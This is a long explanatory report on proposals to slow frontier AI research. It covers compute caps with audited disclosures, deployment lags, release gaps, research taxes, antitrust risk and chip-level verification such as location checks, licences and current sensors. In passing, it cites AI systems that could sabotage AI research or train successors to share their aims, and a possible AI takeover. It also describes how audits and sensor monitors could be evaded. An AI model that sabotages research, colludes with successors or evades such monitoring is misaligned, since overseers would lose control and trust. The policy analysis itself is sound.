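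It is uncertain how closely AI progress follows research compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute and on methods developed through experiments, which also need compute. Compute and the time horizon have both grown at steady rates, so the model implies that if compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would also grow half as fast. IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, reports that the time horizon for software engineering doubles roughly every seven months. Under the model, it would then double roughly every fourteen.

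This result depends on the contestable assumption that experiment compute drives algorithmic progress. The assumption excludes an intelligence explosion in which AI systems doing research keep finding better methods without any more chips, though slowing such an explosion is one of the main purposes of a cap. A cap would still have some effect in that case if it counted the chips those AI systems run on.

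### What a company would report

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the most detailed plan for such a cap, proposes that companies first produce verified compute allocation disclosures (VCADs). These are regular reports of how a company used its computing power, checked by an outside auditor. Companies could then use them to show that they are keeping to a cap.

The company first records every job on its chips in a single database. Each entry gives the hours of chip time, the type of chip, when the job ran and who started it. For research jobs, the company also records the code and datasets. When a model does work for customers or staff, the entry lists the model, the amount of text it processed and whether the output will be used for training. The company also keeps transcripts, except where it has promised a customer not to store them. AI agents can start jobs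 themselves, so the entry for each research job links to the agent that started the job and to any jobs that job started. An auditor could follow those links from a harmless-looking task to the training experiment it served.

Next, the company adds up the chip hours. An hour on an old chip achieves much less than an hour on a new one, so the company converts them all into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. It then sorts the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand, into those that advance capabilities and those that do not. Work that advances both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work, and so does any internal use of AI that supports capabilities work. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle, for instance in spare machines or new racks not yet in use.

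Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as no permitted work would greatly advance capabilities. But somebody still has to judge which work would do that. For example, research into how a model works internally might also suggest how to train a better one.

The company then publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, along with the method, the conversion rates between chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The report also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects classified as outside capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If each draw is independent, a mislabelled project that used 10% of the compute in that category would have about a 96% chance of appearing in a given report. One that used 1% would have only a 26%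 chance, but if it ran all year it could be picked in any of 26 reports. The sampling is therefore likely to include large, lasting projects but may miss small or brief ones.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the report where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, then moving as soon as possible to financial disclosures or to a regulation with serious penalties. Chief executives and boards would then have a personal reason to check whether the figures are true.

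Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the report. Lifland explains that the auditor must establish both that the chips it can see did what the company claims and that the company is not using other chips the auditor cannot see.

### Moving chips from research to customers

A company that stays within a cap on research computing has spare chips. In the blog version of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) show how an example company might use them.

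| Use of compute | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitors that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the remainder is customer use that the company trains on. This use counts towards capabilities, bringing the total for capabilities to 66% before the cap and 20% after it. Roughly 70% of the compute taken from capabilities research goes to customers. Compute for safety and other permitted research nearly triples, but from a very low level.

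Moving chips from research to serving customers costs a company much less than switching them off. The company has to pay for the chips, or for a long lease on them, whether they run or not. Serving customers brings in revenue now and lets customers get more use out of existing models. Calero notes that the industry is short of compute, which suggests that companies could sell much of the extra capacity, although serving 2.7 times as much demand might require lower prices.

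Reallocation also appeals to people with little interest in a slowdown. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested Meta might move more compute from research to serving customers. Leicht adds that cynics might attribute this to Meta being better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. IFP, which worries about slowing innovation, also defines pacing as reallocation. It would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and would encourage companies that passed one to move chips and staff into new applications, safety research or defences for society. Under that version, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

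The company does give up its next model. Customers pay for the best AI they can get, so the extra revenue will not last if a rival keeps its research going and releases something much better. Reallocation is therefore cheap only if rivals slow down too or the company has a large enough lead.

A percentage cap also allows more research compute as a company buys more chips. The example company cuts its research compute by a factor of about 3.4. If its total compute doubled every year, its research compute would return to its previous level in about 21 months without breaking the cap. Extra revenue from customers would help it buy those chips. A limit tied to a fixed amount would avoid this. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) mentions limiting spending on research compute to 10% of all compute spending at the end of 2026.

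Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

A government could also limit research indirectly, by requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on other things. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues suggested at least 70% for serving customers and at least 25% for safety work, which would leave no more than 5% for everything else. That limit is far stricter than the 19% in Larsen and Dean's example. Requiring 100% for customers would completely pause work on improving models.

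Companies would have to publish all code and results from the computing power set aside for safety research, with limited exceptions. Auditors would then not need to decide whether each project was really about safety, because a company that used this computing power to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors, and outsiders could spot flagrant abuse. The drawback is that useful discoveries would also reach every rival, including foreign and careless ones, so a company might advance the whole field while following the rule.

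Lifland and colleagues propose that the government measure the abilities of frontier models and adjust the minimums accordingly. They suggest including some private benchmarks, because public ones would be easy to game.

### Limiting which models do the research

A deployment lag directly limits automated AI research by keeping the newest models out of it for a set period, such as nine months. A deployment freeze instead bars any model above a fixed level of capability from doing AI research at any time. Westover suggests a six-month lag or a ban on using any model made after January 2026.

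In November 2026, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued for blocking the internal use of new models rather than moving compute around, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments. Lifland and Dean (2026) replied in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that a compute cap is about as good or slightly better, though they said they might well change their minds. If politics were no obstacle, they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a deployment lag has long-term and structural benefits. They think the two are close enough that supporters should push for whichever is clearly more feasible.

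Going back to AI models from nine months earlier takes away only part of a company's speed while people still do much of the research. Once AI does most of the research and improves quickly, a nine-month-old model is far weaker than the newest one, so the same rule slows the company much more. Such a lag also addresses a danger that a cap does not. Lifland and colleagues note that it delays the point at which AI systems can sabotage AI research or train their successors to share their aims.

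Lifland argues that checking a lag takes almost the same apparatus as checking a cap, although a lag sounds easier because the auditor seems to need only the age of each model. The auditor has to confirm that no internal job runs a forbidden model, which requires telling internal jobs from customers' jobs. The company must also not use a publicly available model for its research, whether its own or a competitor's. The auditor still has to account for all of the company's chips, since the company could run a forbidden model on an unchecked machine.

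### Longer gaps between releases

The simplest alternative needs no access to the company. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a minimum time between a company's frontier releases. Each company would delay its next release by two weeks, and the required gap would grow by two weeks after each release until it reached perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Companies would use the extra time for safety tests and outside review.

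Anyone can see when a company releases a model, although somebody has to decide which releases count as frontier models. No company gives up much at any one step, and if one defects, the others can shorten their gaps again. The post compares this to nuclear arms control, where rivals accepted gradual limits more readily than a sudden stop. The New START treaty, for example, gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet its main limits. The post also suggests that Chinese companies might join because a few weeks' delay would matter little to them while they are months behind.

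However, a company that waits 24 weeks to release a model can still use it from the start to build the next one. Its private models would move further ahead of those available to the public, which IFP regards as a danger in itself. Longer release gaps would help outside defenders prepare for each new model, but they would do little against an intelligence explosion.

### Calero's cap with a tax below it

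Calero combines a hard cap on the compute each company could use for research in a year with a tax on use below the cap. The tax would apply only above a level of use high enough to exempt small companies, and its rate would rise with use. A separate limit on single training runs would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one very large model. The tax needs legislation, so this goes beyond a voluntary limit, but governments would enforce it as they enforce other taxes.

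A cap and a tax on research computing power suit different dangers. If harm might jump suddenly once research passes some speed, as with loss of control over AI, a government should set a cap because it limits the quantity of computing power directly. If harm grows smoothly, as with disruption to which society needs time to adapt, a tax lets the most valuable research continue and prices out the rest. Companies will probably be willing to pay more as AI becomes more profitable, so the tax would slow research less over time. This would also somewhat reduce the overhang, meaning the potential for a burst of rapid progress once the limits end.

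A company could earn a higher cap by winning approval for a safety case. Safety research would then allow it to do more capabilities research, giving it a commercial reason to do safety work that its customers would not pay for. Judging safety cases is difficult, though, and a plain cap avoids the need to do it. Westover objects to relying on safety cases now, because nobody knows even in theory how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors might approve dangerous work under commercial pressure.

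Calero would count every calculation, including those in failed runs, while Dean and Larsen count hours of chip time. A company limited by hours can get more research out of each hour by using its chips more efficiently. Calero also admits that a cap on each company restricts the leaders first and lets others catch up, that a company might split itself into several to get several allowances, and that progress would continue through published research.

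### Would the reports be honest?

Leicht thinks limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they also seem fairly easy to game. A company can break a research cap in two general ways, either by labeling capabilities research as something else or by doing the research on computers it does not report.

Mislabelling can happen without a deliberate lie. If staff know that permitted projects get chips more easily, they will describe their work as fitting the permitted categories, and the figures can become inaccurate even though everyone believes their own description. Dean and Larsen worry most about mislabelling and the use of compute outside the company, and would have companies state explicitly that they are doing neither. They also acknowledge that executives might deceive the auditor, or that a group of employees might hide work from their leaders.

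As a rough check, Calero suggests subtracting the compute that serves customers from the company's total and comparing the result with the research compute it reports. This catches inconsistent figures, but it fails if the company has inflated the customer figure. A cap on training runs helps in that case because a very large run is hard to disguise as anything else.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a real slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% despite those incentives. Nobody has tried this auditing on a company that wanted to cheat, so the figure is an informed guess. Hardware that measures what chips do could eventually provide a separate check.

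How much a 6% error matters depends on how strict the cap is. If the error is 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 19% for capabilities research might really be using 25%, about a third more. That would weaken the slowdown but not end it. Under the minimum shares that Lifland and colleagues suggested, which leave at most 5% for other work, the same error would let a company do more than twice as much research as the rule allows. Auditing this imprecise can therefore work for a moderate cap but not for a near-halt.

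### When a rival does not join

Even if every report is honest, a company may leave because another company never joined. In a September 2026 NBC News interview, summarised in ClawBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg rejects calls for industrywide AI slowdown* (2026), Zuckerberg rejected calls for an industry-wide slowdown. Meta might still move compute to customers, since Zuckerberg could favour that for commercial reasons. But a company that moves compute for profit will stop when research looks more profitable.

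Suppose two companies have equal amounts of compute, and one cuts the share it uses for capabilities research from 64% to 19% while the other stays at 64%. The second company then has 3.4 times as much research compute, but its speed advantage would be smaller because researchers cannot split every problem into experiments that run in parallel. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that an advantage of about 3.5 times in compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At about that rate, the capped company would lose a three-month lead in about six and a half months.

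A company with far more compute than its rivals can limit its research more without falling behind. Parrack makes this argument for the United States as a whole, which has about nine times as much AI compute as China and could match Chinese research with a fraction of that compute. The argument does not apply to an American company whose closest rival is another American company with similar data centres.

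Supporters hope that verified reports will encourage companies to join. At present a company that says it has slowed down cannot prove it, so its rivals gain nothing by believing it. Larsen and Dean think verified figures could lead to a "race to the top", in which companies match each other's restraint as the evidence of danger grows. Westover adds that slowing down now, at a real sacrifice, is far more convincing than promising to stop later. Companies have revised their promises to pause, so rivals have good reason to want this kind of evidence.

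No frontier company appears to have adopted a cap on research compute or a VCAD by early December 2026, less than three weeks after Dean and Larsen published their plan. The nearest measures are both Anthropic's. One is a 14-day deployment lag, about a thirteenth of the six months that Westover suggests. The other is a commitment in Amodei's September essay to give outside evaluators desks, access badges and laptops inside the company. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, notes that this was the only one of the essay's three steps that Anthropic committed to, while the other two were requests to everyone else. These evaluators might also be able to audit compute if Anthropic let them see the records.

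### Antitrust law

Companies could reassure each other by agreeing on a cap, but that might be illegal. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this makes the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

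The plaintiffs rely mainly on public statements. On 12 September Amodei published the essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement the same day. The plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July statement in which AI workers described the pressure not to slow down alone. A court would have to decide whether statements like these amount to an agreement, and nobody in September had announced a common cap or schedule.

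The plaintiffs object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. On that view, one company could lawfully cap its own research and publish a VCAD. Its legal risk would increase the more its decision depended on promises from rivals, although those promises are what would make the cap viable.

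Reallocation might look better in court than other kinds of slowdown, since subscribers would get more computing power straight away. But they would still wait longer for better models than under full competition, which is the harm the plaintiffs allege. Frequent, detailed reports could also be a problem, because competition authorities are wary of rivals sharing information about how they use their capacity. Publishing only broad totals and leaving the details to an independent auditor would lower that risk.

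Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think companies needed to wait for an exemption or legislation to start. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies, because they could use an exemption to collude and stifle competition. President Trump has also rejected the calls for regulation. Acting alone is therefore the safest option for a company that wants to act soon, but a cap also hurts a company most when its competitors don't have one.

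### The hazards that remain

A research cap avoids most of the hazards of enforcement. A company that breaks it might face bad publicity, a lawsuit or a fine, but nobody would have a reason to attack its data centres. Inspectors do not have to watch programmers outside the participating companies, and governments do not have to shut down a large and profitable industry, because the chips keep running.

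Some surveillance remains inside the companies, because the database would record every researcher's work and many of customers' conversations with AI. Auditors who read it would also see a company's most valuable methods, so spies would want access. Leaving out the transcripts that a company has promised customers not to store would protect those customers but give auditors less to check.

If a government takes over the cap, officials gain a power they may use badly. Calero considers introducing a weak cap early, because it would meet less resistance and the government could tighten it later. But a government that already has this power may use it when another policy would work better.

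Careless developers could also ignore a voluntary cap and overtake the careful ones. Larsen and Dean hope to gain a year, but they think even that would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to set up a more durable system.

A company could break out of the cap quickly, because it keeps the chips it reassigns to serving customers. The example company could return its research share to 64% as soon as it was willing to turn customers away, which would more than triple its research compute. If it reported this honestly, its rivals would find out within about two weeks. Under a purely voluntary cap, their main response would be to abandon their own limits.

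## Limits built into AI chips and data centres

An auditor who checks a research cap relies mostly on the company's own records. Supporters of chip-level mechanisms want the hardware to supply the evidence, and in some designs to enforce the limit too. If a government could confirm that a rival's chips are in the declared data centres and run only permitted work, it would need fewer inspectors and spies and have less reason to threaten a data centre on suspicion.

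The tools could also make an agreement cheaper. David (in Somerville) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stay off. With working verification tools, the data centres could go back to serving customers while training remained paused. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) make a similar argument in *How to Catch a GPU* and expect cheaper verification to increase political support. But hardware would probably reduce the work of inspectors without replacing them. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors.

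### Why chips are a usable control point

Very few companies have the machines needed to make advanced AI chips, whereas a developer can copy a training method in seconds. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could therefore track each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and, in the worst case, stop production. They assess only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

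Even with this narrow supply chain, chips reach unauthorised buyers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* repeats an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies.

Large numbers of chips are also expensive and hard to hide. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips cost hundreds of millions of dollars and draw about 10 megawatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above that size, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones.

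### Checking where a chip is

The best-developed mechanism is location verification. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A chip in Beijing could not answer a server in Singapore in less than about 30 milliseconds. The operator could delay the chip's reply to make it seem farther away, but could not speed the reply up. Several servers can narrow down the chip's location, though usually not to one building.

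Location verification already exists. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) mentions demonstrations on H100 chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). In December, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing ("neoclouds") to use the service. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls.

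In September 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged in *Tracking AI Chips* that a system of this kind would have a feasible but non-trivial cost. It would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they think its supporters have paid too little attention to its shortcomings. They recommend following up the leads with physical inspections. A chip that stops replying might have been smuggled, but it might also be broken or unplugged.

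A location check also cannot show who is using a chip or for what. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Hendrix, 2026). All those chips could pass a location check. In a slowdown, a check could confirm that a company had not moved its declared chips to a secret site, but it could not distinguish a chip serving customers from one training the next model.

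### Licences that run out

An expiring licence restricts what a chip can do, whereas location verification only reports where the chip is. A regulator would issue a digitally signed licence for a particular chip, valid for a set time or number of calculations. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would check the signature and stop or slow the chip once the licence ran out. The operator could load each new licence by hand, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

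With this design, the chips stop working unless the regulator renews their licences, so nobody has to catch a violator and decide on a punishment. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the design to reduce inspectors' ongoing work. But a licence for a million chip hours limits only the amount of computing, so the regulator would still not know whether the owner used those hours for medical research or for a forbidden training run.

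In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that includes expiring licences and is meant to stop training runs above a set size. They concede that some of their mechanisms are not ready to deploy, particularly those that need hardware changes. Using this kind of licensing to govern AI is still only a proposal.

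### Limits on how many chips can work together

Al Ramiah and colleagues also want chips to enforce a ceiling on training compute, and give 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling. A counter on each chip would not be enough, because a training run can be split across many chips. An H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so it would need more than 300 years to reach the ceiling alone. A cluster of 100,000 could reach it in about 28 hours at full speed, without any chip doing an unusual amount of work.

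One option is to limit how many chips can work together. In a "fixed set", each chip exchanges data quickly with a preset group of others and slowly, or not at all, with the rest. Large training runs need constant, fast communication among thousands of chips, so a small enough group could run models for customers but would be poorly suited to training a frontier model. Manufacturers already know how to slow a chip's connections, and Nvidia did so in 2022 to sell chips in China under the export rules of the time. However, a fixed set that a determined owner couldn't bypass still exists only as a design.

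If the aim is to slow AI research, the limit would apply to the wrong part of the work. Calero estimates that most research compute goes to experiments and similar work, much of which could fit inside small groups of chips. Developers could also learn to train across slower connections. Groups small enough to prevent that might be too small to serve the largest models to customers.

### Records of what the chips did

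A signed workload record is meant to show what a chip has been running. The chip, or a secure processor beside it, signs a statement of which program and model the chip loaded, and an auditor compares the statement with the company's declaration. Some AI chips can already sign statements about the software they run. Nobody has yet built this into a system that two rival governments could use to account for all the work in a large data centre.

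For training, the developer could save the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. A verifier would then repeat some randomly chosen steps and check that they lead from one saved version to the next. This could confirm that a declared run happened as described, but it could not rule out another run on undeclared chips.

Cryptographers have made progress on verifying inference, the everyday use of a trained model, while keeping the model secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that uses short mathematical proofs called zkSNARKs. The provider first commits to a model, in effect fixing a digital fingerprint of it, and can then prove that a given response came from that model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing requirements. They would suit a deployment lag, but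 a company could still use a newer model for responses it did not declare.

An agreement using these methods could pause all training or allow it within limits. Inference-only verification could support a pause by establishing that the monitored chips only run permitted models. Training verification would check that training stays within the agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, thinks the field increasingly favours the first approach and warns against relying on it entirely, although training verification is arguably harder. The warning is reasonable because much safety research involves training models, so an agreement that could verify only inference might stop some of the work that the pause was meant to make time for.

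Few people are building any of this. In August 2026 TIME reported on "a small group of engineers" working on technology that could make a slowdown possible (*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026)). Lui names Amodo, an engineering company, among those working on inference-only verification. In May, a workshop on verifying AI development drew just over 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). They discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about an AI system without unrestricted access to its weights or to the data centre.

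### Rules that can change after the sale

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would combine many of these functions. In a 2025 design by Petrie and colleagues, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a separate secure processor sits with the AI chip inside a protective enclosure. The processor examines what goes in and out and blocks work that breaks the current rules. Those rules might limit the size of a training run, require a licence or require a signed record for an auditor.

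The parties could update the rules without replacing the chips. This is useful because nobody knows which kinds of AI work will be dangerous in five years, and a chip with a fixed limit might allow the wrong ones. But buyers would have to accept rules that did not exist when they bought the chips. The design also requires new hardware and an enclosure that reveals or resists attempts to open it, and it is not yet a product.

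### Watching from outside the chip

Monitoring equipment outside the chip avoids some of these problems. The inspecting side can build its own sensors and attach them to existing hardware, so it would not need to trust the manufacturer's keys. The sensors might measure power use or network traffic, and would not need to read the company's models or its customers' data.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson used a coil to measure the electric current flowing to a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip used for most AI work. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training or doing inference, then fitted a statistical model only to the permitted activities, idling and inference, so the inspector did not need examples of cheating. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training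 that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is tolerable for one chip, but at the same rate 10,000 chips with separate monitors would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. One event is too few to estimate the rate well, and inspectors could combine signals from many chips, so a real system might do much better. The more serious weakness is the recording of permitted work that the monitor learns from. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor may later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. An inspector would therefore have to control or closely supervise the recording, which means being in the building at least once.

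This working prototype has been tested in an experiment but not in a hostile data centre. A new kind of permitted model might also draw current in an unfamiliar pattern, so frequent changes to customers' workloads would probably require new recordings.

### Who holds the keys?

Each of these mechanisms gives somebody power over the chip's owner. How dangerous that power is depends a lot on whether the mechanism only reports on the chip or also restricts its use.

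| Mechanism | Reports or restricts | Who holds the keys or controls | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Reports | The operator of the servers | Leaking locations or raising a false alarm |
| Expiring licence | Restricts | The body that signs licences | Stopping chips by refusing to renew |
| Limit on linked chips | Restricts | The manufacturer that sets the groups | Letting favoured buyers link more chips |
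| Signed workload record | Reports | The manufacturer whose keys the chips carry | Helping someone to forge records |
| Flexible guarantee | Both | The parties that can change the rules | Imposing rules the owner never accepted |
| Outside sensor | Reports | The inspector who installs and calibrates it | Inventing or ignoring a violation |

If a location check or a sensor raises an alarm, governments still have to decide how to respond, and they can first ask for an explanation or send an inspector. A built-in restriction takes effect at once, which deters cheating better but leaves less time to correct a mistake.

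Al Ramiah and colleagues mention hardware that could shut down large clusters remotely or automatically when they pass a threshold, and four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include a kill switch. Switching off a data centre is much better than bombing it, because nobody dies in an explosion and the owner can switch the machines on again once the dispute is over. But hospitals, banks and armies may depend on the same machines, and a government that loses them all at once could treat the shutdown as an attack. If one country controls the switch for another country's data centres, the switch is itself a means of coercion, and using it would look a lot like sabotage.

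Sharing the keys helps, but how much depends on what happens when the parties disagree. If American and Chinese chips need a monthly signature from both governments to keep running, either government can stop both countries' chips by refusing to sign. This protects each side against a rival that cheats, and Plan A, a proposal for an international slowdown, relies on exchanging "continue" messages for a similar reason. But a quarrel over trade or Taiwan could then shut down much of both economies. If one signature were enough, the arrangement would not restrain either government, because each could keep its own chips running.

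A third possibility is to require both signatures only to change the rules, while chips keep running under the old rules by default. Neither side could then shut down the other's chips on its own. But starting a pause would also require both sides' consent, so they would have to agree on the limits in advance.

CSET's researchers favour splitting responsibility for location checks. A single body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking its location, even if the chip changed hands several times. A certified third party would run the servers, because a neutral operator would reduce conflicts of interest. But CSET designed this arrangement for American export controls, with a US agency certifying the operator, so Beijing would have little reason to regard that operator as neutral.

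### The dispute over backdoors

Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's normal protections. Parameter reports that the officials also blocked Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia hardware after national security reviews. Buyers who cannot tell a location check from a hidden off-switch have a reason to prefer Chinese chips. If enough of them do, an American mechanism will cover less of the computing power that an agreement with China would need to count.

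The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group, argues that compulsory location features would create vulnerabilities in the chips, and so in the systems that the United States and its allies run on them. This objection is stronger for licences than for location checks. An attacker who broke into a location service might learn where chips are or falsify their positions, while one who stole a licensing key might stop or unlock thousands of chips at once.

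Nvidia has accepted tracking but not remote shutdown. When it introduced its location software in December 2025, it denied that the software contained a "kill switch" (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*). In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still called compulsory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports compulsory tracking, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) adds that Foster had nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

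The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports compulsory tracking, replies that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use, so sending location data too would need little technical change. It also calls the industry's position a Catch-22, because trade associations want proof that tracking works worldwide before anyone may require it worldwide. These points are a stronger response to the claim that tracking is infeasible than to the security objection, because even a small addition to the software can contain a serious flaw.

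Open designs would help with security, because experts from both countries could look for flaws and hidden functions. They would also have to check that the finished chips matched the design, perhaps by taking apart a random sample. Privacy-preserving proofs like FlashProve address the fear of espionage, since the verifier could confirm which model ran without seeing its weights. Neither of these would reassure a government whose main fear is that somebody else can stop its chips. The safest mechanism for that government is one that can send reports but can't stop the chips.

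### Chip-security bills in the United States

Congress has been considering compulsory location checks since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act to keep advanced chips from reaching China illegally. There is now little doubt that smuggling is a problem, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled (*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026)).

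According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the bill would require advanced chips to have built-in location verification within 180 days of becoming law, before anyone could export them or transfer them within a foreign country. An August 2025 version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year and asked for technology that was "feasible and appropriate". The bill would also give the Commerce Secretary a year to study protection against tampering and ways to verify workloads, and the Secretary could require further mechanisms within two years after that.

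The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in late March 2026, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office, reported that senators planned to add the Act to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills that would restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Act had still not become law at that point. A separate bill to reward people who report chip smuggling had passed the Senate in May, according to Senator Warner's office (2026), but still needed House approval.

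The Chip Security Act could pay for technology that a slowdown would use, but it would not be enough to verify one. It applies only to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so China would learn nothing from it about the American data centres where much frontier training happens. An agreement between the two countries would need the same checks on both sides. Chinese officials may find those checks harder to accept if they first see the technology used to keep chips from China.

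### The chips already sold

A new mechanism covers existing chips only if their owners can add it as software or attach sensors. If the Chip Security Act became law at the end of 2026 and officials used all the time it allows, location checks would become compulsory in mid-2027. Any further requirements, such as workload verification, might not apply until the end of 2029, and then only to new exports. Changes to the chip itself also have to wait until a new design has been developed, tested and manufactured.

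As new chips were added, the old ones would supply a shrinking share of the world's AI computing power. If that power doubled every year and every new chip carried the mechanism, chips without it would supply half the total after one year and a quarter after two. But the old chips would still exist, and whether someone could use them to break an agreement would depend on how many they could gather, not on their share of the world total. The number needed will fall as training methods improve.

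Nobody has a complete list of existing AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on counts by the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that 20.2 million frontier AI chips existed worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch had identified the buildings that house only 15% of all the chips, although it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources.

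Even a small part of the untraced stock could matter. Ten thousand H100s, about the number at which satellites may start to miss a data centre, could do a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in roughly a month at 40% of full speed. Today's largest runs are far larger, but 300,000 chips would be enough for thirty such sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the hardest part of an agreement. They are more optimistic about chips in monitored buildings, where inspectors can combine several kinds of evidence and cut the power if doubts remain. They do not rely on protections inside the chip alone, because an owner with enough time and skill may defeat them. Under their proposal, states would declare their existing chips when joining the agreement and move them into monitored data centres. Sensors outside the chip might then cover older chips, though it is unclear whether they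 would work in every case. States would therefore depend heavily on inspectors for the first years of an agreement, even though better hardware is supposed to reduce the inspectors' work.

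## Slowing AI through step-by-step regulation

Most frontier AI companies operate under a government that can already inspect them, fine them and take them to court. That government can slow them down by passing a law, without needing a new kind of chip or a treaty, and can pass a stronger law if the first proves too weak. Supporters of this incremental approach expect each law to result in the trained officials and evidence needed for the next.

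### The case for domestic regulators

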